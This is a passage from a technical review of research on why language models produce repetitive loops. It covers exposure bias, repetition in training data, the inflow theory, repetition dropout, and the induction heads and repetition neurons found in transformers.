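These remedies rested on the assumption that exposure bias was a serious problem. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by up to 100 more words taken either from the real article or from the model's own continuation. The model then wrote another 20 words. If exposure bias builds up, the new words should be clearly better after human text than after the model's own, and the gap should grow as the context gets longer.

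Automatic scores for quality and diversity were at most about 1% better after human text than after the model's own, and the gap hardly grew with length. Crowdworkers also saw little difference in quality, rating the new words 3.61 out of 5 after 60 words of human text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's, on a scale starting at 0. Their ratings for how well the words fit the context differed slightly more, at 3.93 and 3.80, partly because the model's contexts were themselves less coherent.

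In a separate experiment, He et al. measured prediction error directly. They treated one trained model as the source of "human" text, which gave them the true probabilities, and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's predictions were at most about 3% further from the true probabilities after its own text than after the first model's text. After text with shuffled words, they were almost 90% further away, so the test could detect a context that confused the model.

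Even then the model tended to recover. The longer it wrote after a shuffled or partly random passage, the closer its output came to normal quality. After 120 random words, it wrote a grammatical but absurd sentence about an official who "died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot".

A 2019 draft of the same work, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, explains why the effect might be small. A model should learn to predict best in the contexts most common in its training data, and a well-trained model also produces those contexts most often. The draft describes a toy model with the reverse pattern. It starts 90% of its texts with the letter after which it predicts worst, and its error is 1.8 times as large after its own text as after real text. Likelihood training is unlikely to produce such a model.

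This argument holds for sampling. Greedy decoding can lead to contexts that are rare both in human writing and in the model's own samples, where training has had little opportunity to correct the model's predictions. He et al. used unmodified sampling, with some checks using the 40 most probable tokens, and did not count loops. Their results fit the finding that GPT-2 Large rarely loops when sampled, but they don't show whether a model recovers under greedy decoding.

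The draft also reports tests of ScratchGAN, a model trained to produce text that a classifier can't distinguish from human text. ScratchGAN mostly predicted better after its own text than after human text, so it had no exposure bias by this measure. Its writing was still worse than a likelihood-trained model's.

### Accumulated error and repeated text

Arora and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion using longer texts. They had the smallest GPT-2 extend 20,000 Wikipedia passages from 50 tokens to 512, and used another copy of GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia, to approximate human writers. They added up the first model's error over each continuation and calculated how far the total exceeded the total expected from its error rate on human text.

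The total error grew nearly with the square of the length. The excess also varied with the decoding rule:

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 partial texts | 70% | 80.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 89.9% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22.2% |
| Sampling, nothing excluded | 39% | 18.8% |
| 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 16.9% |
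| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 15.6% |
| Human text | – | 2.7% |

Decoding rules with more excess error generally produced more repetition, which Arora and colleagues take as evidence that exposure bias contributes to it. But repetition could also cause excess error, since a loop is a context that people almost never write. The two measures are also only loosely related. Greedy decoding had only a quarter more excess error than nucleus sampling but four times as much repetition, and beam search had more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition.

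The stand-in for human writers is also a GPT-2 model, so it probably assigns a high probability to continuing an established loop. If it does, the comparison will show little error inside the loop, where the text is worst.

The excess of 39% under unmodified sampling is much larger than the effect He and colleagues found. The longer texts may account for some of the difference. The choice of models may account for more, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages, while its stand-in was trained further on Wikipedia. As GPT-2's continuations drifted away from the style of Wikipedia, the two models' predictions could have diverged more. In He and colleagues' prediction test, by contrast, the smaller model was trained on text from the same source that was later used to evaluate it.

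The study establishes that ordinary perplexity is a poor test for exposure bias. Perplexity is measured only on human text, so it can't show how a model behaves when it continues its own output. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997), but only at 0.40 with the accumulated error per token.

Less exposure bias doesn't necessarily mean less repetition. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), which introduces the training method GOLD, reports that in question generation, a likelihood-trained model's output got much worse as it got longer, while the GOLD model's quality stayed fairly stable. When both models were given human-written text as context, accuracy barely changed with length, so the paper attributes the decline to exposure bias. But on a different task, Ji and colleagues' story test, GOLD produced far more repetition than likelihood training.

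### What happens before a loop

Chiang and Chen studied loops directly. They reasoned that if exposure bias causes a loop, the model must first make mistakes that put the network into a state that real text rarely produces. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web pages. About 93% of its greedy continuations looped, compared with fewer than 1% of its continuations under each sampling rule.

To look for early mistakes, they compared 50 greedy continuations with the real ones, stopping before the repeated passage first appeared. They identified the model's text in 78% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Including the first appearance of the passage raised this to 92%. The model's text was often less informative or less relevant to the opening.

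Chiang and Chen then compared the network's internal states during generation with its states on real text by counting how many real-text states lay nearby. As generation went on, the count fell quickly for greedy text but only slightly for sampled text. About ten tokens before the second copy of the repeated passage, the greedy count dropped below that of the real continuation. The result was less clear when they compared against the model's training pages, because the count rose sharply before falling again. They suggest that the model was mistaking its unnatural text for something familiar.

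Both of their conditions were therefore met, at least roughly, but they are necessary rather than sufficient. Greedy text tends to be bland whether or not it loops, and the experiment did not test whether correcting the early mistakes would stop the loops. Chiang and Chen conclude only that exposure bias is probably part of the cause.

Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that mistakes are needed at all. They took five sentences from a web page, added one to three copies of another sentence, and measured how closely the model's continuation matched that sentence. The scores use ROUGE-L, an overlap measure from 0 to 1:

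| Copies in the context | Sentence from a GPT-2 loop | First sentence of a Wikipedia article | Last sentence of a Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The model was much more likely to repeat sentences from loops. But each additional copy of an ordinary human sentence also made the model more likely to repeat it, even though the sentence contained no model errors.

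### Newer models and their own mistakes

Much more capable models can also do worse after their own errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of many five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

A model that gets each turn right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost always right on the first turn, but its chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns because its accuracy on each turn declined as the task went on.

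To test whether the length of the conversation alone caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

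This is direct evidence that a model's own mistakes can cause more mistakes, because the researchers varied the mistakes while keeping the length of the conversation the same. The effect isn't inevitable, since Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possible reason is that the conversation left out the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that didn't reason first.

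The experiment measured wrong sums, not loops. Sinha and colleagues found something closer to repetition when they reviewed failed runs by agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. One shopping agent fell into "an endless loop of query reformulation and paging through irrelevant results". These estimates are rough because it's often hard to tell which step of such a task was wrong.

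### On-policy distillation

To address compounding errors in imitation learning, Ross, Bagnell and others had proposed letting the learner act and having an expert label the correct action in each situation it reached. In 2021, Chiang and Chen wrote that this was generally not feasible for text because no expert was available to label the model's output. Stronger language models can now provide those labels.

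In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text that its teacher wrote, so the training contexts still differ from the ones it will produce itself. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, which for a student text *y* of *N* tokens is

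$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\,\sim\,\text{student}}\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid y_{<i}),\;p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid y_{<i})\bigr)\right]$$

Here *D* is a divergence between the two distributions, and $y_{<i}$ is everything the student has generated before token *i*. This avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling. If the student generates "black" where the original text had "green", the teacher's prediction is also conditioned on "black" and can give "coffee" a high probability.

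The method has spread quickly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions in which the teacher is a copy of the student given extra information, such as a worked solution. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (November 2026) applies the method earlier in training, where the student continues passages from ordinary training text and a fixed teacher scores the continuations.

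On-policy distillation reduces the mismatch by design, but it doesn't always prevent loops. The self-distilled models in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* had trained on their own answers and still sometimes looped, so the researchers added an unlikelihood penalty.

The teacher may contribute to repetition. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the reverse KL divergence, a common choice for *D*, strongly penalizes student text to which the teacher gives a low probability. But the teacher is conditioned on the same repeated text as the student, so if it is also subject to self-reinforcement, it will give another copy a high probability after the first few. Its guidance should therefore be most useful around the first repeat and much less useful once the loop is established.

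### Why the error takes the form of repetition

Exposure bias explains well why a model can keep producing abnormal text once its context is abnormal. Likelihood training rarely includes text like the model's own worst output, so the model learns little about how to return to normal text after it. This applies especially to greedy decoding, which has no random sampling that could lead back to normal text by chance.

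Exposure bias doesn't explain why the output repeats. A model continuing from unfamiliar text could go wrong in many ways, and Huszár expected it to produce "a seemingly random string of symbols". The model tested by Tianxing He and colleagues recovered from shuffled and random words, which are at least as far from human writing as a repeated sentence. But repetition leads to more repetition, even when a person wrote the repeated sentence. The model must have learned something that favors copying, and exposure bias at most leaves that tendency uncorrected.

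Continuing a loop may not be a prediction error. A record full of wrong sums probably contains more of them further on, and a line that appears three times in a row on a page may well appear a fourth time. If such pages usually continue this way, a model that writes the fourth copy is predicting its training data correctly, and by the definition above there is no exposure bias at that point. Whether they do depends on how often the training text repeats itself and what comes after the repeats.

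## Repetition in the training data

People reuse words far more often than chance would predict. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes computational linguist Kenneth Church's result that once a topical word has appeared in a text, the chance that it appears again is about 50%. If the word has probability *p* of appearing, the probability that it appears twice is about *p*/2, whereas independent uses would give *p*². A surname that occurs in one article in 1,000 therefore occurs twice in about one article in 2,000, rather than one in a million.

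A model predicts text better if it learns that recently used words tend to recur. Speech recognition researchers used this pattern long before today's neural networks by adding a cache, which gives extra probability to recent words. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, a 1994 thesis, reports that caches improved language models by 8% to 23%. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) added a cache to already trained neural networks.

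Newer networks can learn to copy without a separate cache, because their attention layers look up earlier words in the text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia articles. Almost half were grammatical, and the rest were split about evenly between terms tied to the article's subject and stock phrases such as "pair of". When the researchers hid the earlier occurrence from GPT-2, the probability of the later one fell noticeably only for the subject terms, so the model could predict the others without copying.

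*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measures how well copying works in a text using frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text, and reliability is how often these repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 40%. A is followed by B again and E by F again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the final F, so the reliability is 50%. Natural passages of 1,024 tokens almost always contain at least one repeated pair, and such pairs encourage a network to develop copying circuits.

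The rule a model learns from this can be correct and still cause loops. Even if copying is right only half the time, greedy decoding will copy at every step as long as no other token is more probable. Each copied token also lengthens the match with the earlier passage, which can make the next copy more probable.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so training data contains few examples of what follows a repeated sentence. A model that has repeated a sentence may therefore keep copying it, where a human writer would stop once the repetition had served its purpose.

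### The high-inflow theory

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) traces repetition to the structure of language itself. It begins with a first-order Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. The model's matrix *B* gives the probability $B_{ij}$ that word *j* follows word *i*. The inflow of word *j* is the sum of its column, $\sum_i B_{ij}$, so it is high when many different words tend to lead to *j*.

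Consider a language with three words:

| Current word | Next: the | Next: cat | Next: dog | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Inflow** | **1.6** | **0.55** | **0.55** | |

After "the", the chance that the next four words are "cat the cat the" is (0.45 × 0.8)², or 13%. The same loop with "dog" is equally likely, so the chance of either loop is 26%. In a balanced version, where every word leads to each of the other two with probability 0.45, each word has an inflow of 0.9 and the chance of either loop is 8%.

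Fu and colleagues summarize a model's tendency to repeat in a quantity they call the average repetition probability:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here *n* is the vocabulary size and ζ is the share of entries in *B* above zero, so ζ*n* is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up each word's chance of recurring after 2*k* steps, which is long enough for two trips around a loop of *k* words. *R* is 1.16 for the language in the table and 0.91 for the balanced one. Because *R* can exceed 1, it is an index, not a probability. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so ζ*n* is 1 and *R* can be infinite. A greedy Markov model that never stops must loop, because once a word recurs, the same words follow it again.

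Their main result about inflow is an upper limit on *R*, which holds under a condition on the matrix:

$$R\le\frac{\lVert B^2\rVert_*}{\min_i\left[\zeta n-\tfrac12(\text{row}_i+\text{col}_i)\right]}$$

The numerator measures the overall size of $B^2$, and $\text{row}_i$ and $\text{col}_i$ are the sums of its *i*th row and column. The column sum is a word's inflow over two steps. As this inflow grows, the denominator can shrink and the limit can rise.

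But a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher *R*. Suppose each of three words follows any word, including itself, with probability 0.3. Changing the three probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 after every word raises the limit from 0.37 to 0.67, yet *R* stays at 0.37.

Fu and colleagues also tested a remedy, rebalanced encoding, which merges pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens when the second word is very likely to follow the first. On Wikitext-103, its repetition rate was 15.6%, compared with 19.5% for nucleus sampling, with the temperature adjusted so that both methods produced text about as predictable as human text. Human judges scored the two methods almost equally for repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38. In a sample in the paper, the model still wrote repeatedly that a battalion "was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom" in different months of 1971.

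A more basic problem is that the theory starts from a first-order Markov model, which can't show self-reinforcement. In such a model, the probability of "oranges" after "love" is the same the first time and the fiftieth. The model can return to a word often, but its chance of leaving a loop never falls. Fu and colleagues extend their analysis to models that use the whole text by treating the differences from a Markov model as small, independent changes that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates that assumption because it repeatedly raises the same probabilities.

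Copying is useful when a text has consistent repeated patterns, as when "network" keeps following "neural" in an article about machine learning. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that text generated from fixed word-pair probabilities often has no such patterns. High inflow may help explain how a text returns to a common word, but it can't explain why the model gives the repetition a higher probability each time.

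### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li and colleagues tested how training data influences repetition, using Wikitext-103 and samples of web pages, legal texts, medical papers and arXiv papers. They sorted each dataset by rep-2, the repetition rate for pairs of tokens, and divided it into six shards with equal numbers of words. They then trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on each shard and generated text from each model with greedy decoding.

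Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive shards wrote more repetitive text. The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold. In a later experiment on the full Wikitext-103 dataset, for example, human text had a rep-2 of 3.6%, compared with 47.1% for the model's output.

The correlation is strong, but the amplification depends on greedy decoding. Sorting by repetition may also sort by subject and style, since a shard full of lists differs from one full of narrative in more than its repeated pairs. Li and colleagues therefore needed a way to change what a model learned from repetition while keeping the texts the same.

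### Repetition dropout

Li and colleagues' method, repetition dropout, limits the model's use of repeated words as context during training. It finds every two-token sequence that occurs more than once in a passage. In each attention layer separately, it has a 60% chance of hiding all occurrences of a given sequence. The model still has to predict the original text, but it often can't use the repeated words to do so. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens at random.

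The first three columns of numbers show rep-2 in 128-token continuations written with greedy decoding:

| Training | Wikitext-103 | Legal texts | Web pages | Perplexity, Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% | 21.98 |
| Random dropout | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% | 23.50 |
| Repetition dropout | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% | – |

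Repetition dropout cut repetition by about four fifths on Wikitext-103 and the legal texts, and by about two thirds on the web pages. The random control had a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues also used repetition dropout to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which lowered rep-2 from 54.3% to 11.4%.

However, prediction got worse, with perplexity rising by 29% on Wikitext-103 and by 33% on the web pages. This fits the idea that repeated words help a model predict human text. MAUVE, which measures overall resemblance to human writing, rose only from 49.7 to 52.2 on a 100-point scale.

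This is the paper's best evidence that loops depend on what a model learns from ordinary repetition. The model trained on the same texts and still had to predict every repeated phrase, but it had less opportunity to learn to copy. The result is therefore more direct evidence that learned copying causes loops than that repetitive text does.

### A common explanation for earlier remedies

Li and colleagues argue that several earlier remedies worked because they penalized repetition in the training data, although their inventors attributed the problem to different causes. If so, a remedy should keep most of its benefit when applied only to repeated words, but not when applied to the same number of random words.

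They tested this on rebalanced encoding and on ScaleGrad, a method that adjusts the training signal to favor words that haven't yet appeared in the text. All the models were trained on Wikitext-103:

| Method | Share of training words affected | Rep-2 of output |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merge only repeated high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 43.6% |
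| Merge random high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad on all earlier words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words only | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| ScaleGrad on random earlier words | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The merging results fit the argument well. Merging only repeated pairs kept about two thirds of the method's small benefit, while merging random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. This suggests that high inflow alone doesn't explain why the method worked.

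The ScaleGrad results are less clear. Restricting ScaleGrad to repeated words preserved 85% of the reduction in repetition, but restricting it to random earlier words still preserved 70%. Penalizing any word that has already appeared discourages repetition to some extent, so the random version isn't a neutral control.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to unlikelihood training and DITTO but don't run the same test on them. They also point out that repetition dropout keeps the likelihood loss and still removes most repetition, so the loss alone can't cause loops. That conclusion is fair, but a loss that rewards accurate prediction will reward copying whenever the data make copying useful, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

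### Model size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues found that larger models in Meta's OPT family repeated less under greedy decoding. Rep-2, the share of repeated bigrams, fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then more slowly, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated heavily.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found in *From Loops to Oops* that models often shift from repeating themselves to inventing facts as they get larger or train longer. They asked models to list 25 answers to questions that had far fewer correct ones, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. Small Pythia models tended to repeat earlier answers, while larger ones gave more correct answers and also more false ones. An early version of Pythia-6.9B, trained on only 2 to 4 billion tokens, mostly repeated itself, and with further training it also gave more correct and more false answers.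 All the Pythia sizes had the same training data, so the data alone can't explain how much a model repeats. A larger model may have more plausible things to write when it runs out of correct answers.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable responses, usually reduces repetition too. To test whether the amount of repetition in the tuning data mattered, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca (a set of instructions and responses), on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, or on both. They then had each model continue Wikipedia text with greedy decoding.

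| Tuning data | Rep-2 of tuning data | Rep-2 of output | Rep-4 of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% | 38.52% |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% | 8.93% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.67% | 41.63% | 32.29% |
| Wikipedia | 10.31% | 54.10% | 36.80% |

The order matches their theory, and the format alone didn't prevent repetition. But the datasets also differ in content and style, and Alpaca may have taught the model to give short, complete answers. After tuning on Wikipedia, repetition increased only for shorter sequences, since rep-4 fell slightly.

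Clean examples can still reduce repetition in a much newer model. *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), a paper on converting a 27-billion-parameter model to work with bytes instead of tokens, reports that the original Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in two of ten attempts at a long Chinese task. Fine-tuning on 200 clean long examples lowered that rate to 0%. The samples are small, and a model with a true rate of 20% would avoid repetition in all ten attempts about 11% of the time. After fine-tuning on 513 Chinese examples, repetition on English agent tasks fell only from two in ten to one in ten.

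### Different models trained on the same data

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026) compared 17 models and found that models trained on the same corpus can behave differently, at least in very short contexts. This suggests that repetition in the data isn't the only factor. The census starts each model from 96 pairs of random tokens. For each pair, it repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token and keeps only the latest two tokens as context. After many steps, the model may settle on a token that keeps predicting itself.

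Four models of similar size had all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text:

| Model | Starts that reach its most common endpoint | Starts that settle on a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV-169M | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | 57% | 0% |

The difference held across model sizes. In every Pythia model from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, at least 36% of starts settled, compared with at most 5% in GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion. Most of these models tended toward the same token, a line break, but only the Pythia models stayed there. Something besides the corpus and the number of parameters must cause the difference. The type of network alone can't explain it, because Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers.

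The census also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. The share of starts that settled barely changed, from 46% to 43%. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave the two models thousands of common words, each written twice. They differed on whether to write the word a third time in only 2 of 3,471 cases. When neither model repeated the word, they chose the same alternative 64% of the time, compared with 71% for one model run at two levels of numerical precision. Deduplication therefore changed the predictions somewhat more than a change in precision did, but had almost no effect on which words were repeated.

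This is weak evidence against the data explanation. The deduplicated corpus was smaller, so the model was trained on it for about one and a half passes, which repeated much of the text. More importantly, deduplication removes near-copies of whole documents but leaves phrases that recur within a document, which are what Li and colleagues studied. Duplicate documents harm models in other ways. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), duplicates took up 10% of the training computation, and in the worst case a 344-million-parameter model did no better than one trained without duplicates on 67% of the computation.

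The census can't refute Li and colleagues' training experiment either. They changed how a model learned from repetition and measured the effect, while the census compared finished models that also differed in training schedule, tokenizer and other choices. A difference between two model families shows that other factors matter, but repetition in the data may matter too.

The census also measures something very different from ordinary loops, because a two-token context can't hold a repeated sentence and so the model can't become more confident as copies accumulate. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, found that self-repeating tokens disappeared in four of six models when the context grew to 16 tokens. In one model, adding nine tokens of ordinary prose at the start cut the share of starts that settled from 71% to less than 1%. Instruction tuning, which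 often reduces repetition in real text, left one model in the same category even though it greatly improved its ability to follow instructions.

The census provides a check on the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models where a comparison was possible, the most common endpoint was among the top 10% of tokens by inflow. But common words tend to have high inflow, and compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that merging high-inflow pairs helps only when the pairs also repeat.

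Researchers could separate the influence of the data from that of the model by training several network designs on the same six shards and measuring loops in long outputs. If every design looped more when trained on the more repetitive shards, but some designs looped much less than others overall, both explanations would be partly right.

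## Induction heads and other circuits behind repetition

Copying from earlier text improves a model's predictions, so training develops parts of the network that copy. Researchers have located some of these parts and disabled them to see whether repetitive loops stop.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's list separately. The feed-forward network's units are called neurons.

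An attention head compares the current token with every token so far, and each comparison produces a score, $s_i$. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average of the information $v_i$ from each token:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token in effect copies information from that token.

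### The induction circuit

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. Two heads in different layers can together predict that C comes next. At each position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and adds a record of it to the current token's list. C's list therefore records that C came after B. At the second B, the later head attends most to tokens that came after a B. C is the only such token, so the head raises C's score as the next token.

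The later head is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. This works for any tokens, which would explain why even the nonsense sentences in Xu and colleagues' experiment became more probable with repetition.

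The attention formula also suggests why copying gets stronger as a loop continues. Suppose a model has written 100 ordinary tokens and then starts repeating a ten-token sentence. Each earlier copy contains one token that followed a match. If $e^{s_i}$ is 50 for these tokens and 1 for all others, the share of attention on the matching tokens after *n* copies is

$$\frac{50n}{50n+9n+100}$$

The share is 31% after one copy, 46% after two and 72% after ten, and it never exceeds 85%. Xu and colleagues measured probabilities that followed a similar curve, rising steeply and then leveling off.

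Real induction heads vary more than this example suggests. Saanum (2025) gave a model a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in a row and examined four of its induction heads. One attended mostly to the last copy, one to the first and one to all of them, while the fourth also attended to the surrounding words. When Saanum scrambled the third copy, two of the heads did not attend to it.

An earlier match doesn't always trigger copying, because the sentence around the repeated word also matters. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined the heads most responsible for copying in Llama-2-7B and found that they attended strongly to a repeated word in one type of sentence but not in a control sentence.

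### A useful ability that can also cause loops

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads favor "sat on the mat". This continuation is right for a chant, but in a story it is the start of a loop.

The same mechanism may help models learn from their context, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The later token is easier to predict if the model uses the preceding text well. They studied 34 transformers at many stages of training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times.

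Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly early in training in every model with more than one layer. Most of the improvement in in-context learning came at the same time, along with a bump in the training loss. When they changed the network design so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement shifted to that point too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and they describe their overall case as circumstantial.

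Later work has questioned how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that disabling these heads harms in-context learning less than disabling function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples illustrates. Induction heads still appear to be important for exact copying, the ability most relevant to repetition loops.

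Aoyama and colleagues found that a simple equation can predict when induction heads form, using the length of the training passages and the number of passages the model processes per update. The size of the model did not affect the timing.

Repetition in the data also makes similar circuits develop faster. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) trained small models to recall the value paired with a given key in a list. Their performance improved as their attention narrowed to the relevant tokens, and repetition in the training data made this happen sooner. In one model, the third layer joined each key to its value and the fourth selected the right pair, much like the two steps of an induction circuit.

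Training can also discourage copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes the HAPAX models, which had one billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, ignoring the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. In A B C A B, the second A counts toward the loss but the second B doesn't, because it completes a repeated pair. The HAPAX models copy much less than ordinary ones, which suggests that networks develop much of their ability to copy because likelihood training rewards it.

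### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active during loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3-1.8B. In each text, they marked where the repeated passage began for the second time. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens after that point with its average over the 30 tokens before:

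$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\text{after}}-\bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

Only a few neurons had a large difference. The four highest-ranked neurons in Gemma-2B became steadily more active as the loop continued. In all four models, these repetition neurons were most common in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

To test whether the neurons contribute to loops, Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new looping texts from each model and set the neurons to zero from the start of the second copy. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Disabling random neurons had less effect.

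They also tried the reverse, raising the neurons' activation partway through texts that had not looped. This caused more loops than doing the same to random neurons, but the random neurons also caused many, so disturbing the network in almost any way may make repetition more likely.

In one example, Hiraoka and Inui raised the activation of Gemma-2B's repetition neurons while it was writing about kitchen sink drains. The model finished its sentence and then began repeating sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from earlier text, not just the use of words that are easy to repeat.

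Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to these neurons. That share is hard to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate when some neurons are disabled. The interventions also began after the first copy, so they can't show what started the loop.

Repetition neurons and induction heads overlap in depth more in some models than in others. In Gemma-2B, both are common at two depths, but induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In the Pythia and Llama models, their locations don't match closely. The two could still be connected, since a neuron can respond to information from a head several layers earlier.

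### Disabling heads and neurons together

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested that connection in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons. They gave the model ten examples that labeled patterned strings such as "X K X K" as "Foo" and random ones such as "J Z X W" as "Bar", then had it label a new string. Two of the five versions of this task used pairs of words instead of letters.

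They measured the effect on this ability separately from the effect on loops, for which they used 100 looping texts written with greedy decoding.

| Disabled part | Change in correct labels for patterned items | Effect on loops |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | down 2 to 7 points | fewer loops |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | down 38 to 68 points | up to 40% fewer |
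| Top 3% of induction heads | down 53 to 77 points | sharp drop |

The results suggest a trade-off, because the parts with the largest effect on pattern recognition also help sustain loops. However, disabling neurons in the middle layers reduced loops with little harm to performance. In translation tests, it changed BLEU by less than one point, while disabling neurons in the last layers lowered BLEU by 4 to 12 points.

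Some of the decline in the table reflects a general shift toward answering "Bar." After Doan and colleagues disabled the induction heads, this shift raised the model's accuracy on the random items by 3 to 38 percentage points.

Disabling the heads and the last-layer neurons together reduced correct labels for patterned items by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the copying. But if the heads acted only through those neurons, disabling the heads would do no further damage once all the neurons were disabled. The researchers disabled only some of each, so the extra damage from disabling both could mean that the heads were still acting through the remaining neurons, or that the heads and neurons work partly in parallel.

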